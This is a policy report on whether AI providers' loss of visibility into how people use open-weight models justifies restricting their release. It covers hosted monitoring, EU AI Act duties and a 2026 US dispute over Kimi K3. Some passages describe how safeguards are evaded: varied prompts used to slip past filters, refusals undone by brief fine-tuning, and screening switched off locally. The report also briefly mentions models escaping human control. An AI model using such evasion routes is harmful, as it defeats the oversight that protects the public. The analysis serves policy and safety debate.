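# Do providers' needs to know how their AI models are used justify restricting open-weight models?

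## Open weights, hosted models and what a provider can see

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify on their own machines. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's models and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are hosted models. Their makers keep the parameters on servers that they or a partner control, and people use the models through an app or a programming interface.

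A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, but mostly loses that ability once it publishes the model. Some people conclude that governments should restrict open-weight releases, because the provider (the organisation that trained the model) needs to know who uses it, for what, and with what effect. This report calls that knowledge visibility, and the case for restriction based on its loss the visibility argument. A restriction can be any rule that forbids, delays or attaches conditions to the release, download or use of the parameters. Judging the argument requires knowing how much a provider can see when it runs the model itself.

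### What a release contains

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a model's weights, or parameters, as the numbers that the model learns in training and that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. After training, the weights are files, and anyone who has them, standard software and enough hardware can run the model.

A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model runs on a personal computer, but larger models can need far more hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, even in compressed form. The chips cost about $200,000, before servers and electricity. Many users of large open-weight models therefore rent machines or pay another company to run the model for them.

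People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that meets fixed criteria. Most published models come without the training data or the code that produced them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and some carry licences that limit use. (The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, a company that publishes open weights.) In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reject the split between open and closed. They divide an AI system into eight components, including data, source code, weights, and operational control and records, each of which a company can open to a different degree. How much a provider can see of its model's use depends on whether it publishes the weights. A provider that publishes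 them but keeps its training data secret can see no more than one that publishes everything.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a small firm sells a chemistry tutoring app that sends students' questions to a hosted model. The firm is the deployer because it builds a product on a model that somebody else trained.

A firm opens an account before it uses a hosted model, and through that account the provider gets its contact details, billing information and usage statistics. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that, before giving access to certain models or features, the company can also require a legal name, a registered address, a tax or registration number and, in some cases, a physical government identity document with a matching selfie. One person can verify only one organisation.

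When a student types a question, the app adds its own instructions and sends all the text to the provider, whose model needs it to answer. The provider knows which firm sent the text but not which student wrote the question. To help distinguish users, OpenAI recommends but does not require that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the individual user that need not reveal a name.

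OpenAI's software then sorts the request by risk, with particular attention to biology and chemistry. If a user looks suspicious, the service can hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the request fails those checks, the student receives nothing. Otherwise, the service sends the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the results from its classifiers (the programs that sort requests) for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not by default store the content of conversations that pass through its programming interface, except for its most capable models, where it requires 30 days' storage. If its automated systems flag a conversation, however, it may keep the text for up to two years.

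Many models also use tools to search the web, run code or operate a browser. What the provider can see depends on where the tool runs. If Anthropic runs the code, it can keep data from that session for up to 30 days. If the model issues commands to the customer's own computer, the commands pass through Anthropic's service, as do any results that the app sends back, but the files and screenshots stay with the customer. A provider can therefore see a command to open a folder without seeing the folder's contents.

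A provider that hosts its model has considerable power to act on misuse. After repeated high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email to the firm using its model. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the firm's access. It can also block a single user's identifier. If it sees suspicious cybersecurity activity and the firm has not supplied user identifiers, it may suspend the whole firm, which gives firms a reason to supply them. OpenAI can also change the model or the filters around it for every customer at once.

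### The same request through a downloaded copy

To save money, the firm downloads an open-weight model from a public site such as Hugging Face. The provider may learn that somebody downloaded the files, but it may not learn even that, since anyone who already has them can pass them on.

From then on, the student's question goes from the app to a machine that the firm owns or rents, and the answer comes back the same way. No prompt, answer or tool call reaches the provider. The firm can log everything. If it pays another company to run the model, which Solaiman and colleagues call managed hosting, that company also handles the text and may be able to log it. So someone other than the provider may be able to see a request to an open-weight model, though on a private machine that may be only the user.

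Once the weights are released, the provider is also less able to act. Refusals trained into the model remain, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. A licence can forbid a use, but the provider will rarely notice a breach. When it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, which helps only those who choose to install it.

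The person who removes a model's safeguards need not be the person who does the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and argue that what passes between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user can then download.

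### Degrees of visibility

Visibility covers several kinds of knowledge, and a provider can have some without the others. The table compares four of them across four ways of running a model.

| What the provider might know | Hosted, standard terms | Hosted, zero data retention | Open weights, run by another company | Open weights, on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who obtained the model | The account holder, sometimes with verified identity | The same | At most, the company that runs it | At most, that a download took place |
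| Who uses it | The deployer; end users only through identifiers | The same | Nothing directly; the hosting company knows its customers | Nothing directly |
| What they ask | Prompts and answers, often for a limited time | Automated warnings, without the text | Nothing directly; the hosting company may keep logs | Nothing directly |
| What harm follows | Inference from conversations; outside reports | Inference from warnings; outside reports | Outside reports | Outside reports |

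Under zero data retention, the provider stores no copy of a business customer's prompts and answers. Automated checks still run on each request, but they judge it in isolation, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. For that reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for its strongest models since June 2026, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related requests and gives staff only the category and severity of an alert. If it works as described, OpenAI will be able to act on misuse even though its employees can't read the requests.

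The provider of a hosted model may not hold the usage records itself. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Anthropic's rule on retained data applies, but the data stay in Amazon's environment.

The bottom row is the weakest everywhere. A provider can read a request for a persuasive letter and still not know whether the letter went to a landlord or to the victim of a fraud. Tse and colleagues, who regard the loss of monitoring as a serious drawback of open release, concede that hosted providers' view of actual downstream uses "remains narrow". Providers do publish studies of how people use their services, but these describe the conversations far more than what happened as a result.

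Openness also makes model development easier for regulators and researchers to follow. CSET notes that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub let anyone see who publishes models and when new modified versions appear, and that open developers are often more forthcoming than closed ones about how they built their systems. This information reveals little about what people do with models in private.

### Where the claim came from

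OpenAI faced the question early, with its text generator GPT-2. It published small versions of the model first and larger ones later, to give people time to study the effects. OpenAI recalls that it observed no significant misuse and then published the full weights. Other people already had the smaller models, so the company evidently thought it could detect at least serious misuse without running the service itself.

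OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 in June 2020 and offered access only through an interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. The company could widen or narrow access through an interface as it learned more, but it could not withdraw a published model. OpenAI also wanted to see what problems arose when people used AI in the real world, but it gave this as a reason for selling a product, not for withholding the weights.

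In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned the practice into a general theory. He argued that weights are both information and a tool. A provider that publishes them gives away both, whereas one that hosts the model can let people use the tool in certain ways and keep the information. Releasing only part of the information does not give a provider the same control. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for the missing code, and then they could use it without restriction.

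In this theory, a host can set rules about use because it can see whether customers follow them, block those who do not, and change the rules later. Shevlane wrote that a developer cannot directly monitor and police the use of a local copy. He anticipated the objection that hosting concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access.

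Practice has changed a lot since then. OpenAI itself published an open-weight model in August 2025, several other developers now publish weights close to the frontier, and Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models often trail closed ones by only about three months. Some releases combine the two approaches. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights last. The older argument came up again in a 2026 dispute in Washington.

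### Three losses that are easy to confuse

A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how the model is used, enforce safeguards on it, or withdraw it. Discussions tend to conflate these three losses. Tse and colleagues, for example, begin a paragraph on lost visibility with monitoring, then move on to the removal of content filters.

The visibility argument is that providers lose sight of how a model is used when they release its weights. They can recover some of that visibility. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted models, inspect modified versions on public sites, and share warnings about incidents, but do not claim that this closes the gap.

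A provider can limit what a model does without seeing how people use it. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never acquires the corresponding ability, whether or not anyone monitors its users. This protection is limited because a user can supply the missing information along with the question. A provider might also see how a model is used without being able to control it. For example, a deployer could volunteer complete logs from its downloaded copy to a provider that had no way to block requests.

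A provider also does not need to read anyone's prompts to withdraw a hosted model. OpenAI, for example, shut down its interface for generating videos on September 24, 2026. Shevlane mentions that local software could use licence keys that expire, though he expected these to be less secure than hosting. A company can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall ordinary open weights after releasing them.

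The distinction between seeing misuse and being able to stop it affects what counts as evidence. If a criminal strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it for fraud, the case is evidence that the provider could not enforce its rules, and a full transcript might not have helped it do so. The case supports the visibility argument only if knowing about the fraud would have let the provider do something useful, such as warn the victims, alert the police or hold back its next release. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy, because with an identity check at download the provider would know who took the files but could not control what they did with them.

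## Setting out the argument and its versions

A rule that stops people from publishing or using weights needs more support than the fact that providers lose sight of released models. Written out in full, the visibility argument has five premises:

1. The provider of a capable model needs to know how people use it.
2. Providers of hosted models get that knowledge and act on it.
3. A provider that releases its model's weights loses that knowledge.
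4. A restriction would restore the knowledge or prevent the uses that the provider cannot see.
5. The gain from the restriction would exceed its costs.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. Premises 1 to 3 describe a loss, and a person can accept all three and still oppose every proposed restriction. Most of the premises can also be true to different degrees. A provider that catches a tenth of the misuse on its hosted service loses less by publishing its weights than one that catches nearly all of it, so the weaker premise 2 is, the smaller the gain in premise 5.

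Premise 4 offers two routes, and they affect different people. Suppose a law stopped the chemistry tutoring firm from downloading weights. The firm would probably go back to a hosted service, and the provider would again receive the students' questions. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent has strong reason to avoid a service that keeps logs, and would look for a copy already in circulation or a model from a country without the rule. The provider would therefore mostly regain knowledge about people whom nobody needed to watch. The restriction might still be worthwhile if it kept dangerous users from getting a capable model at all, but the benefit would then come from denying them the model rather than from the provider knowing how it is used.

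### Three kinds of need

Premise 1 does not specify why providers need to know how their models are used. Providers have at least three purposes, and some support a restriction more strongly than others.

People who make this argument usually have the prevention of harm in mind. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, attributes the discovery that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system on which Claude runs. Anthropic said that it banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. The potential victims of a biological weapon have no contract with the provider or the user and cannot protect themselves by choosing a different service. Protecting such people is an ordinary reason for the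 law to limit what others may do, so providers' need to know how their models are used could justify such limits.

A provider may also need usage records to comply with a law that makes it responsible for what users do. Such a law cannot justify a restriction by itself, because the legislature could instead exempt providers that have no access to the records, or place the duty on the company that runs the model. Anyone who defends a ban on the ground that publishers of open-weight models could not comply has to explain the duty's purpose, which will usually be to prevent harm.

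Liability rules can, however, discourage open releases without mentioning them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that several American states have sought to make developers of frontier models liable for misuse or modification by third parties. A company has much less power to limit that exposure if it publishes the weights than if it hosts the model itself, so it may decide not to publish.

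Finally, usage data help a provider improve, price and sell its product. A provider may want to host its own model for this reason, but that gives lawmakers no reason to stop another company from publishing one. A provider can also pursue this interest by contract. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. If they comply, Moonshot learns which large firms sell its model and can bargain for more.

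One stored prompt can serve all three purposes, which is why critics suspect closed providers of presenting a commercial interest as a safety concern. A useful check is to ask whether the provider would still need the records if somebody else held them. If a hosting company or a public body could use them to stop an attack just as well, the need is not specific to the provider.

### From a provider's need to a limit on others

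When another company publishes its own weights, OpenAI can still see as much of how people use GPT-6 Astra as it could before. Any provider that wants to know how its models are used can keep its weights private, so a restriction would change the behavior only of providers willing to publish theirs. Those providers have decided they can do without this knowledge, so their own need for it is a strange reason to stop them from publishing.

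The argument works better if premise 1 becomes the claim that members of the public who are at risk need someone to know how others use capable models. But then that someone need not be the provider.

Kimi K3, the model that revived the debate in July 2026, shows how much the difference matters. An American firm that gives up its downloaded copy can use Moonshot's hosted service instead, but Moonshot would then receive its prompts. That visibility is itself a security problem, and American officials would hardly count it as a gain. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department and favours limits on Chinese models, says one advantage of open weights is that a firm can run them on American hardware and send no data to China.

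In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for machines. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. A government defending such a system would need to cite a public interest rather than a company's wish to monitor its users.

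### The software objection

Even the public version of the argument seems to cover far too much, because the publisher of almost any downloadable program can't see how people use it either. Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, makes this comparison in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Anyone can copy and change Drupal's code without asking permission, and a site owner could use it to run a fraudulent website. Buytaert holds the site owner responsible for that, not the Drupal project. If lost visibility were enough to justify a restriction, it would also justify restricting Drupal, spreadsheets and encryption tools.

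Defenders of restriction can reply that a capable AI model could do much more serious harm than software like Drupal, and that nobody can undo its release. The second point does less to set AI apart, since Drupal's developers cannot recall old copies either. Irreversibility matters because the harm could be so severe. Society can live with the permanent release of a tool that some people use for fraudulent websites, but perhaps not of one that makes a pandemic much easier to start.

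Buytaert firmly supports open weights but calls irreversibility the strongest argument against them. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, not fraud or ordinary abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he believed one eventually would.

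The reply from severity greatly narrows the visibility argument. The argument no longer applies to the many models that cannot do catastrophic damage, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls "a public good". The reply also makes visibility less important. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, that would be a reason to keep its weights private no matter how much the provider could see of its use. Since a provider can do little about misuse after releasing the weights, even when it knows of it, what it learns from testing beforehand matters much more.

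Governments already restrict some dangerous technologies, but it is not obvious which precedent fits open-weight models. AI Frontiers accepts export controls on intrusion software and weapons control systems, and liability for software that facilitates piracy, because these rules are targeted. It opposes similar limits on general-purpose technology unless there is good evidence of serious risk. Lanzos, in *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, compares open-weight models to nuclear technology, chemical weapons and their ingredients. The ingredients are probably the closest match, since many have ordinary industrial uses and governments control their export without banning them outright.

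In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that society can wait to restrict open-weight models because governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and he thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to bring a ban. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small disaster might not come in time. Waiting is also risky because a ban passed after the first attack would stop later releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. It is safe only if none of those models can do catastrophic harm.

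### Responsibility follows control

As an alternative to the visibility argument, Buytaert proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choice that made the harm possible. The provider of a hosted model controls most of the important choices, whereas open weights divide them among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it displays about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on uploaded files. The company that builds a product controls which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system logs. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

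More than a decade ago, Buytaert wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for software. He has since dropped the idea, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

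Applied to visibility, the principle moves the duty to know how a model is used from the provider to the deployer. The tutoring firm that runs a downloaded model can keep logs, notice a student who repeatedly asks about nerve agents, and close the account without the provider's help. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a similar point in economic terms, arguing that firms that provide access to models are often best positioned to detect and stop abuse. These firms include OpenAI when it hosts its own model and cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models. AI Frontiers adds businesses that never handle the model, such as banks that block transactions and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic biology services.

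The control principle fails in the case that worries people most, when one person runs a model on a private machine in order to do harm. The deployer and the wrongdoer are then the same person, so a duty to monitor oneself is useless. The law can punish him afterwards, but that is too late to prevent a mass killing. The last party with control who might have acted differently is the developer who released the weights. Applied consistently, the control principle therefore supports blocking some releases.

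Buytaert accepts this, but only if the government has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking the release would reduce the danger and not merely move access to another country or distribution channel. The requirement about moving access is premise 4, with the burden of proof on the government.

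### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks, and costs far less than comparable American models.

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was showing signs that it could ban cutting-edge Chinese models. Anonymous sources described four plans, most or all of them from the previous year:

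- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
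- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models, based on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who worried about harm to innovation stopped all four plans, but some of those officials had since left. The sources cited fears about cybersecurity and hidden backdoors, and none of the plans would have shown a provider how people used its model. The order on hosting came closest to the control principle because it would have made companies that handle the traffic liable, though it concerned security breaches rather than what customers did with the model.

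The administration's public position was narrower. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". But the administration also defended open-weight models in general, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Moonshot denied the charge, which concerned how it built the model, not who used it. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on July 24 that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, and argued against an outright ban.

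The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same date. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on his personal X account. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend.

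The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They wrote that the original developer cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They therefore accept most of premise 3. They mainly dispute premise 5, because they believe a prohibition would do more damage to competition and defence than it would prevent. They also answer premise 2 by saying that closed models can be misused or can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A hosted provider's observations are private, so the public has to rely on the provider's own account of what it found and did.

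Amodei replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, in a statement on Anthropic's website. His main concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States has. He wrote that open weights are irrelevant to that danger because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. His other concern was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems.

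He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones on this second danger, citing the loss of visibility, enforcement and recall. He still rejected banning American businesses from using such models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". So he accepts premise 3 and denies premise 4.

His objection applies to the ban that officials were reportedly considering, but not to a rule against publishing dangerous weights in the first place, which would affect everyone who had not yet obtained a copy. On such a rule, Amodei said only that Anthropic does not advocate a ban on open-weight models "as a category", and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests. He did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that failed. Alexander found the statement ambiguous on this point, since the industry expects open-weight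 models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported accusations that Anthropic was defending its own business. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, *The New York Times* later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. This is in tension with OpenAI's signature on the letter, though OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role. Anthropic declined to comment. According to the same report, officials had also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but the administration backed off for the time being after the industry protested. In August, the White House published a voluntary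 framework for AI developers that left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Who favours restricting releases

No prominent participant in the 2026 dispute argues for a ban on open weights based only on providers' need to know how their models are used. Alexander looked for the people leading the side against open weights and concluded that "Nobody's admitted to it." He found that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral, and that the few with policies that would rule out open weights treated this as collateral damage. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves such models, says that even a campaign to stop frontier AI development does not require a ban on open weights.

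Several writers want to restrict some releases, mostly because of what the models can do. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a blanket ban but would outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed a mandatory safety review, because he thinks a review without that power would be ineffective. He worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. He thinks such a ban could be effective because American law can reach the repositories and cloud companies that most people would use to obtain or run the weights.

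*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes published tests for Chinese models, followed by rules that could bar American firms from hosting those that pose a risk. It cites the models' security flaws and their agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Such rules could push users from hosting companies, which can keep logs, to private machines, whose use outsiders can't log. If visibility into how the models are used were the only concern, the rules might make matters worse.

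Other proposals would set conditions on release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing a model's weights only when there is credible evidence about its risks, because nobody can contain a model after release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems. In future, some weights might be available only to verified users and for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. This last proposal is the closest to the visibility argument, because the publisher would at least know who had obtained the weights and what they had promised to do with them.

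Lanzos takes the hardest line, writing that open-weight language models "should be banned and heavily regulated". He is not a prominent figure, and he objects to the loss of control in general, listing likely abusers from fraudsters to terrorists. The remedy he describes is milder than "banned" suggests, consisting of licensed access, controlled distribution, mandatory evaluation and accountability.

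*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, gives the fullest statement of the monitoring problem. It lists "Use Cannot Be Monitored" as one of three reasons why defences that work for closed models fail for open ones, along with removable guardrails and anonymous downloads. A user who controls the hardware can switch off any program that screens the model's answers. The post's author nonetheless opposes regulating open models today and wants people to look for alternatives before the risks become extreme.

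## Checking whether providers have a duty to monitor use

A provider might need to know how people use its model because the law requires it. Lawmakers could change such a duty, but if one already exists, some open releases may be illegal now, and a government could stop them without passing a new law. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing this duty, so it needs the most careful reading.

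### What the EU exempts open models from

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, these are models that can generate language, images or video and whose training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that serve as a rough measure of a model's size. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, their providers must:

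- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the copyright rules in the EU's code of practice, they must also warn users in the model's documentation against infringing uses, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains.

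The four duties concern how the provider built the model and what the model can do, and none requires the provider to know what anyone does with it. At this level the Act does not require any provider to monitor use, so the exemption does not excuse open developers from monitoring.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on "model usage". That term presumably means how to use the model rather than records of what people have done with it. A company that withholds some of these licence rights may have to provide the full documentation even though anyone can download its model.

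### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act's definition of that term, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security or society "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

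The reason for the exemption also explains its limit. BDO says the exemption exists because open models can boost research and innovation and bring transparency. Outsiders can examine published weights, which partly replaces the documents a regulator would otherwise request. But this does not stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid, and systemic risk is defined by how far harm can spread, whatever the licence.

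The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk have additional obligations, such as notifying the Commission and taking steps to ensure the model's safety and security. Article 55 of the Act sets these out. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. It also requires them to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

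The Act does not settle whether "keep track of" means that a provider must be able to reconstruct what users did or only that it must collect what it can reasonably find out. Under the first reading, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but an open developer could comply with the second. The Act does allow providers to show compliance by following a code of practice.

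### What counts as monitoring

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, and providers may comply by other adequate means. Companies that sign it promise to monitor a model after release and to take eleven example methods into account. The table shows which of these methods work when the provider has no access to user logs.

| Method in the Code | Does it work without user logs? |
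|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from end users | Yes, if people running downloaded copies know where to send it |
| Anonymous reporting channels | Yes |
| Forms for reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws | Yes |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes |
| Frequent talks with affected groups | Yes |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes |
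| Supporting outside research on the model | Yes |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Mostly no, though a watermark might identify some outputs found in public |
| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and resulting incidents | Partly, because the provider depends on outside reports |
| Monitoring features hidden from outsiders, such as private reasoning | Mostly irrelevant, because anyone running the weights can read the reasoning |

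Eight of the eleven methods work without logs, and the Code requires signatories to consider the listed methods, not to use all of them. An open developer could therefore build a respectable monitoring programme from public sources and volunteers. The law could accept such a programme even if it discovered very little.

The Code requires a signatory to monitor its model directly in one case, when the signatory offers products or services that contain the model. A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access through its own interface must monitor the model on that interface, but not copies that other people run.

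Publishing weights can help a signatory comply. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an established reference model. Signatories may provide access through an interface, on their own hardware or "by making the model parameters publicly available for download". The drafters evidently did not regard open release as a breach of the monitoring duty. Other passages also treat publication as lawful. For example, the duty to protect weights from theft ends once the provider makes them public.

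*Beyond the Binary* describes the Code as more lenient still. It reports that because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. But the monitoring measure contains no exception for open models. A developer of open weights that tested thoroughly before release and then ignored all news of misuse would not meet the measure.

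### Reporting a serious incident

The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for firms that modify the model or build on it, to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

Suppose criminals use a modified copy of an open-weight model to disable part of a power grid, and the provider learns from the police that its model was involved. Under the Code, it must send the AI Office a first report within two days. It would have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the provider knows or has reason to suspect that its model was involved, even if the attack happened earlier.

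The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its role, what the provider has done or will do, and what it recommends to the authorities. The police and the victims could supply most of this information. The provider must update the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, then submit a final version within 60 days.

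The final report is harder for an open developer, because it must include an analysis of the root cause, with the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. A hosted provider could look these up if it still had the conversation, but the developer of the downloaded model would need the attackers' computer. Signatories have to provide this information only "to the best of their knowledge", and must record in the report anything they lack. A developer that never had the prompts can therefore meet its commitment by saying so, though the regulator learns much less.

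One passage supports a stricter reading. The Code's preamble explains that providers cannot track serious incidents "only in retrospect", because the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost by the time they hear of an incident. They should therefore have processes for documenting that information beforehand. This supports keeping logs for a hosted service. The developer of an open-weight model could keep records of its model versions, test results and outside warnings, and a regulator could reasonably object if it kept none. But the passage is hard to read as a ban on open release, because the Code provides for open release so often.

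The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers are about two months old, so providers have had little time to learn how strictly the Commission will interpret "keep track of".

An open release could still break EU law if the model were too dangerous. Signatories to the Code may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case users remove safeguards. Their safeguards must suit the way they distribute the model and withstand attempts to retrain it. The Code's examples include withholding the weights at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. If a provider could keep a model's risks acceptable only by monitoring users and filtering their requests, it could not lawfully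 publish the weights. This restriction would not apply to a model that was safe enough without those protections.

### California and New York

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have come much closer to requiring visibility into use. According to Nobel and colleagues, it set monitoring and post-release obligations that developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met.

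After the veto, the governor asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harm after release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. A reporting system collects information from whoever has it, so it does not depend on the developer seeing each use.

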